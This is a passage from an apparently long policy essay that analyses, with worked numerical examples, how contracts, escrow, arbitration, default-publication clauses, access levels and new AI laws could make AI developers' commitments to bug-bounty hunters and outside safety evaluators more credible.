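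In the earlier bounty example, a contract can make the developer's promise more or less credible. A report is worth $60,000 to the developer, the bounty is $25,000, and the fallback is worth $15,000. Suppose the developer guarantees $15,000 by contract for any attack that passes a published test, and pays another $10,000 at its discretion if its staff consider the flaw serious. Cheating then saves it only $10,000. If cheated hunters stop sending reports altogether, the developer's promise becomes much more credible.

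But a hunter who no longer expects the developer to pay the extra $10,000 can still collect the guaranteed $15,000. She has little reason to look for serious flaws, so her reports may be worth only $45,000 on average. The developer still earns $30,000 per report, which is what it can fall back on if hunters stop trusting it.

| Terms, and what hunters do after a breach | Saved by cheating | Fallback | Gain per honored deal | Smallest δ at which the developer pays |
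|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee, and hunters leave | $25,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | 0.56 |
| $15,000 guaranteed, and hunters leave | $10,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | 0.33 |
| $15,000 guaranteed, and hunters stay for it | $10,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | 0.67 |
| The same, with guaranteed reports worth $50,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 | $0 | None below 1 |

The guarantee does more harm than good once the developer can earn over $27,000 from each report without anyone's trust.

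In the working paper's main numerical example, no discretionary bonus is credible if the court's measure is very accurate. If the measure is useless, the largest credible bonus is about 69% of the ideal one. That share peaks at about 74%, when the measure is just inaccurate enough that a purely formal contract would break even. A mediocre measure therefore supports trust best in this example, because it makes the relationship more valuable without making a purely formal contract a profitable alternative for the firm.

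Watson, Miller and Olsen are more hopeful about outside enforcement. They assume that two sides can renegotiate everything after a breach, including how far they trust each other. Under that assumption, they find that better outside enforcement always supports informal promises. In their leading example, a manager and a worker sign a contract that requires intense monitoring in every future period, then agree each period to milder monitoring for that period. The intense monitoring happens only if their talks fail. A developer and an evaluator could do something similar by signing a contract that gives the evaluator very strong publication rights. The evaluator would agree to relax those rights for each report as long as the developer treats the evaluator well.

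The hopeful result probably fits evaluators better than bounty hunters, because METR can renegotiate with OpenAI after a dispute, while hundreds of hunters who have never met can't do so as a group. The older warning still applies to public bounties, and a platform could address it by suspending a company's whole program, including the guaranteed part, after a proven breach.

### Escrow and outside arbitration

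A developer that puts a bounty in escrow hands the money to somebody else before the hunter starts work. If e is the amount out of its reach, refusing to pay saves only b − e:

b − e ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (v − b − o)

The student with a δ of 0.2 could threaten the developer with a loss of only $5,000. That threat would be enough if $20,000 of her $25,000 were already in escrow, because the developer could then withhold only the remaining $5,000. The developer would give up perhaps $2,000 a year in interest on the escrowed money.

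Escrow protects a hunter against a dishonest refusal only if someone other than the developer decides when to release the money. Immunefi, the cryptocurrency bounty platform, has tried both escrow and arbitration. Companies can deposit funds in a vault that hunters can inspect on a public blockchain, and the platform's "Bug Bounty Court" hears disputes. A visible balance matters a good deal in cryptocurrency, where a project may vanish before it pays, but less for OpenAI or Google, which can easily afford $25,000. Their hunters worry about whether the company will agree to pay, so arbitration would help them more.

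Suppose cheated hunters take half of their cases to an arbitrator, who rules correctly in 80% of them. The developer then has to pay the $25,000 in 40% of all cases, so cheating saves it $15,000 on average. If it also has to pay a $10,000 fee each time it loses, the average saving falls to $11,000, and the smallest sufficient δ falls from 0.56 to about 0.35.

Arbitration costs money, and free appeals would attract people whose worthless reports the developer had correctly rejected. A refundable deposit would deter most of them, because someone with one chance in a thousand of winning $25,000 won't risk $500, while a hunter with a strong case will. The developer would also have to keep a copy of the model as it was when the hunter tested it, so that the arbitrator could repeat the attack.

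An arbitrator's decision is easier to enforce abroad than a court's, since more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty on recognizing arbitration awards. Published decisions would also let other bounty hunters see who was at fault without trusting either side's story. None of the leading AI developers appears to offer escrow or binding outside arbitration for its bounties.

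### Publishing unless the developer objects in time

The contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing, so OpenAI can block a report by not replying. A default-publication clause instead lets the tester publish unless the developer objects within perhaps 30 days of receiving the draft.

A review deadline makes a broken promise easier to recognize. When the developer's lawyers have held a draft for three months, the evaluator can't tell whether they are hiding something or are just slow. In the earlier example, breaking the promise to let an evaluator publish would cost the developer $12 million in future cooperation. But if the evaluator would recognize only one deliberate delay in 20, stalling would cost the developer $600,000 on average, so it would stall a report that would cost it $1 million in sales. With a deadline, the developer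 would have to refuse openly and risk the whole $12 million. It would still refuse if the report threatened a $50 million launch.

Other fields have tried allowing publication by default. Universities that do research for companies commonly give the sponsor a month or two to look for confidential information and patentable ideas, but no veto. Google's Project Zero goes further and publishes without ever asking for consent. The main danger for AI developers is that an overworked legal team misses a deadline and a working jailbreak goes online. A contract could exclude step-by-step attack instructions from default publication and still allow everything else.

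The contract also needs to limit the grounds on which the developer can object, or the developer will object every time. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, for example, doesn't let OpenAI request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, which is the kind of redaction a developer would be most tempted to request. However, almost any unfavorable finding about an unreleased model rests on confidential information, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead.

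California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, limits how developers may redact the documents it requires them to publish. A developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A contract with an evaluator could use the same wording. Giving a false reason for a redaction would then be riskier for the developer, because a judge might later read the original.

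### OpenAI's September principles

On September 22, 2026, ten days after Altman's pledge of employee-like access, OpenAI published four areas it wants outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

These words are milder than the 2025 contract terms. A company that may *request* a redaction has less power than one whose approval is needed for the whole text, provided the evaluator can say no. But a request can be close to a veto when the company also controls the evaluator's access next year. Transluce also uses the word "request" in describing its agreement with OpenAI. It isn't clear whether Transluce could still publish if the board committee that can hear their disputes sided with OpenAI.

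Delaying publication to give a developer time to fix a flaw is reasonable when attackers could use the flaw. A delay makes less sense for other findings. If an evaluator concludes that OpenAI's staff ignored their own safety rules, publishing that conclusion doesn't help attackers, and delaying it mostly spares the company embarrassment.

OpenAI's first area for assessment is its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of some activity, such as training a model or letting its staff use it. The argument must make specific claims that evidence can test, and state its assumptions and the remaining risk. OpenAI wants outsiders to judge whether the evidence is sound, whether its teams followed the conditions they set, and whether its training methods reward deception.

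Asking assessors to check specific claims makes OpenAI's promises clearer. A claim that a certain monitor covers every internal use of a model can be shown to be false, unlike a statement such as "We take monitoring seriously." If an evaluator finds a gap in the monitor, other testers can see that the claim was wrong without having to decide whether OpenAI acted in good faith. But OpenAI writes the claims, so it can leave out questions it would rather not answer. Principles on a website also protect an evaluator in court only if OpenAI puts them in the agreement.

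### Who settles disputes, and for how long

A board committee may hear OpenAI's disputes with evaluators, but it isn't very independent of the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company's restructuring, nine of the 11 members of the OpenAI Foundation's board also sit on the for-profit company's board. The other two are Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who became the committee's chair in 2024. Because Kolter isn't on the for-profit board, he at least has no duty to the company's investors.

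In commercial arbitration, each side usually picks one arbitrator and those two pick a third. An evaluator and a developer could do the same before the work starts, and agree that the panel must rule on any dispute over access or redaction within ten days. The panel would make a bad refusal more damaging to the party that refuses, as in a bounty dispute. Because the panel would have to see confidential material, finding three people whom both sides trust with it could take a while. No leading developer is known to have agreed to such a panel.

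Long-term access commitments can lower the expected cost to an evaluator of publishing a candid report. In the last section's example, candor raised the evaluator's chance of losing access by 25 percentage points, for an expected cost of $1 million. Softening the report cost only $600,000, so the evaluator softened it. If its contract ran for several years and let the developer end it early only for a security breach, candor might raise that chance by 10 points. The expected cost of candor would then be $400,000, less than the cost of softening, so a selfish evaluator would publish in full.

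The contract should bind only the developer, so that the evaluator can still threaten to leave. If the evaluator has promised to stay for five years, the developer can behave badly and still benefit from the evaluator's name, and that fallback weakens trust. A fixed end date is also a problem, because neither side has much to lose in the last months. They could avoid this by extending the contract by a year every year, so that it always has at least two years left.

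Developers understandably dislike this kind of commitment, because they would still have to let in an evaluator that did poor work or lost its best people. Anthropic has promised permanent access to evaluators in general, but that doesn't stop it from replacing any particular one. OpenAI's plan for a fuller assessment by Transluce is still only an intention.

### Names for levels of access

Altman's phrase "employee-like access" let OpenAI and its critics disagree about what he had promised. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes more precise terms. It separates access to the model, information about the model and time for the work, then combines them into three levels:

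| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking questions and reading the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Everything, including the ability to fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the results |

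The time testers get also varies. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some other assessments have lasted more than 20 business days.

Access levels help other people notice when a promise is broken, though they don't increase the penalty for breaking it. If a developer promises AL2 and the evaluator reports that it could only ask the model questions, nobody needs to argue about what the promise meant. Levels would also make published records of requests and refusals easier to compare, since a reader can't easily compare Transluce's record of its requests to OpenAI with one from another company unless both use the same terms. Keeping such a record takes almost no effort, but providing deeper access takes up staff time at the developer and makes leaks more damaging. For instance, an evaluator can work out some details of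 a model's design from the probabilities it returns.

Shared names for access levels work only if people define them the same way. OpenAI's September document offers "grey box access" for testing safeguards, which sounds like AL2, but OpenAI may mean something else by it. The three levels were also designed for testing what a model can do, and they don't cover interviews with staff, which OpenAI's pilots restrict, or internal Slack messages, which none of the four evaluators in those pilots can read.

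### What the law gives testers

Most of the new AI laws put duties on developers and leave it to governments to enforce them.

| Measure | What matters to testers | Who enforces it | What a tester can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluation, "appropriate" access, no retaliation, a limit on delaying publication | The European Commission | Nothing directly |
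| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework that covers the use of third parties | The state attorney general | Nothing, though some employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | The state | Nothing |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | A yearly independent audit | The state | Its own contract, if a developer hires it |
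| White House accord of September 2026 | Independent audits | Nobody | Nothing |

The European code has the strongest provisions for outside testing. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Most leading developers have signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched for an evaluator and found none. They also agree to give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

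The code also lets these evaluators publish their findings by default. A signatory may not retaliate against them, in court or by closing their accounts, for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules. The company's disclosure policy may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the danger. Anthropic's bounty rules, by contrast, set no limit on the delay.

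An evaluator still can't take a company to court merely for breaking the code, because the company made its commitments to the Commission. But under the act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, that is $900 million, so even a 6% chance of the maximum fine would outweigh a launch worth $50 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, who don't need an invitation from the developer.

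The word "appropriate" is the weak point, because the code accepts access that matches "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative methods without defining any of them. *Expanding External Access* maps these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If this mapping is right, a developer could comply by letting evaluators query a model while telling them very little about it.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, but a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it uses them, and must follow that framework. This gives developers a way to make their promises more credible. If Anthropic wrote METR's access into its framework and then withdrew that access, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with a $50 million launch. METR couldn't sue, and Anthropic could change the framework first, though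 it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

The law bars a developer from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a major danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and staff can sue if it does. It doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients, so an engineer who tells an outside evaluator such as Apollo about a broken monitor is not clearly protected, though she would be if she told the attorney general. The law also doesn't protect evaluators themselves from retaliation, because they aren't the developer's employees.

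New York's RAISE Act covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. It helps testers mainly by making serious incidents known sooner. An evaluator that reads about a failure three days after it is discovered can ask about it while the records are still recent.

Illinois's law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a developer criticized by its auditor will no longer be able to stop being audited, but it may still be able to choose another auditor. Assigning auditors at random removed that weakness in Gujarat.

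The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as its six signatories. The accord is a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and the controls come with board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

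The six rivals have some reason to expose one another, but they may all prefer an easy standard. The accord is vague, which makes it easy to keep. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's November pilots plausibly satisfy it, even though they fall short of Altman's pledge.

The accord has since become more specific. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Anybody can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. A public deadline may strengthen the auditors' bargaining position, because a developer that can't agree terms in time will be embarrassed in front of the White House and its competitors. But it may also lead a developer in a hurry to choose whichever auditor asks for the least.

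### Whether compulsory audits become box-ticking

Critics worry that compulsory audits will become a paperwork exercise. Regulators need rules that they can apply to every company, so they tend to ask whether a document exists and whether staff followed it. Developers would get certificates for passing these checks, and the few people who could find unexpected problems would spend their time on checklists instead.

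The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check the developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them or by asking whether a quiz about germs measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of biology. In a robustness assessment, they use methods of their own choice or attack the model as a criminal would. A law can describe confirmatory work fairly easily, but it is much harder to order someone to find a problem that nobody has thought of. The forum also notes that few organizations can do rigorous work of either kind. The shortage is real, although the forum represents the developers, who prefer to choose the timing and depth of assessments themselves.

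Audits could also crowd out open-ended testing by improving the developer's fallback. In the earlier example, an evaluator's credible reports were worth $3 million per release more to the developer than its fallback, which gave it $12 million to lose by breaking its promises. If a legal certificate satisfies half of the customers who used to care about those reports, the reports are worth only $1.5 million per release more than the fallback, and the developer has $6 million to lose. It would then suppress a report that would cost it $8 million, although it would have let the evaluator publish the same report before the law took effect.

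The crowding-out argument assumes that customers accept the certificate as a substitute for open-ended testing. If they learn that it covers only paperwork, the developer can't rely on it much, and the audit may help open-ended testers rather than displace them. If an auditor confirms that a monitoring log is complete, METR can spend its time looking for what the log doesn't record instead of checking the log. The forum expects developers to combine both kinds of assessment for models near a dangerous threshold.

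Compulsory audits also reach developers that would never have invited METR or Apollo. Those companies have no open-ended testing for an audit to displace, so even a dull audit is a clear improvement. Poor audits can also get better, as they did in Gujarat once plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors.

Lawmakers could also protect some open-ended work directly, for example by reserving a third of each audit's hours for questions that the auditor chooses and the developer doesn't see in advance. An auditor could waste those hours, and a regulator would have trouble proving it, but a good auditor would have the time and the right to follow up on something odd.
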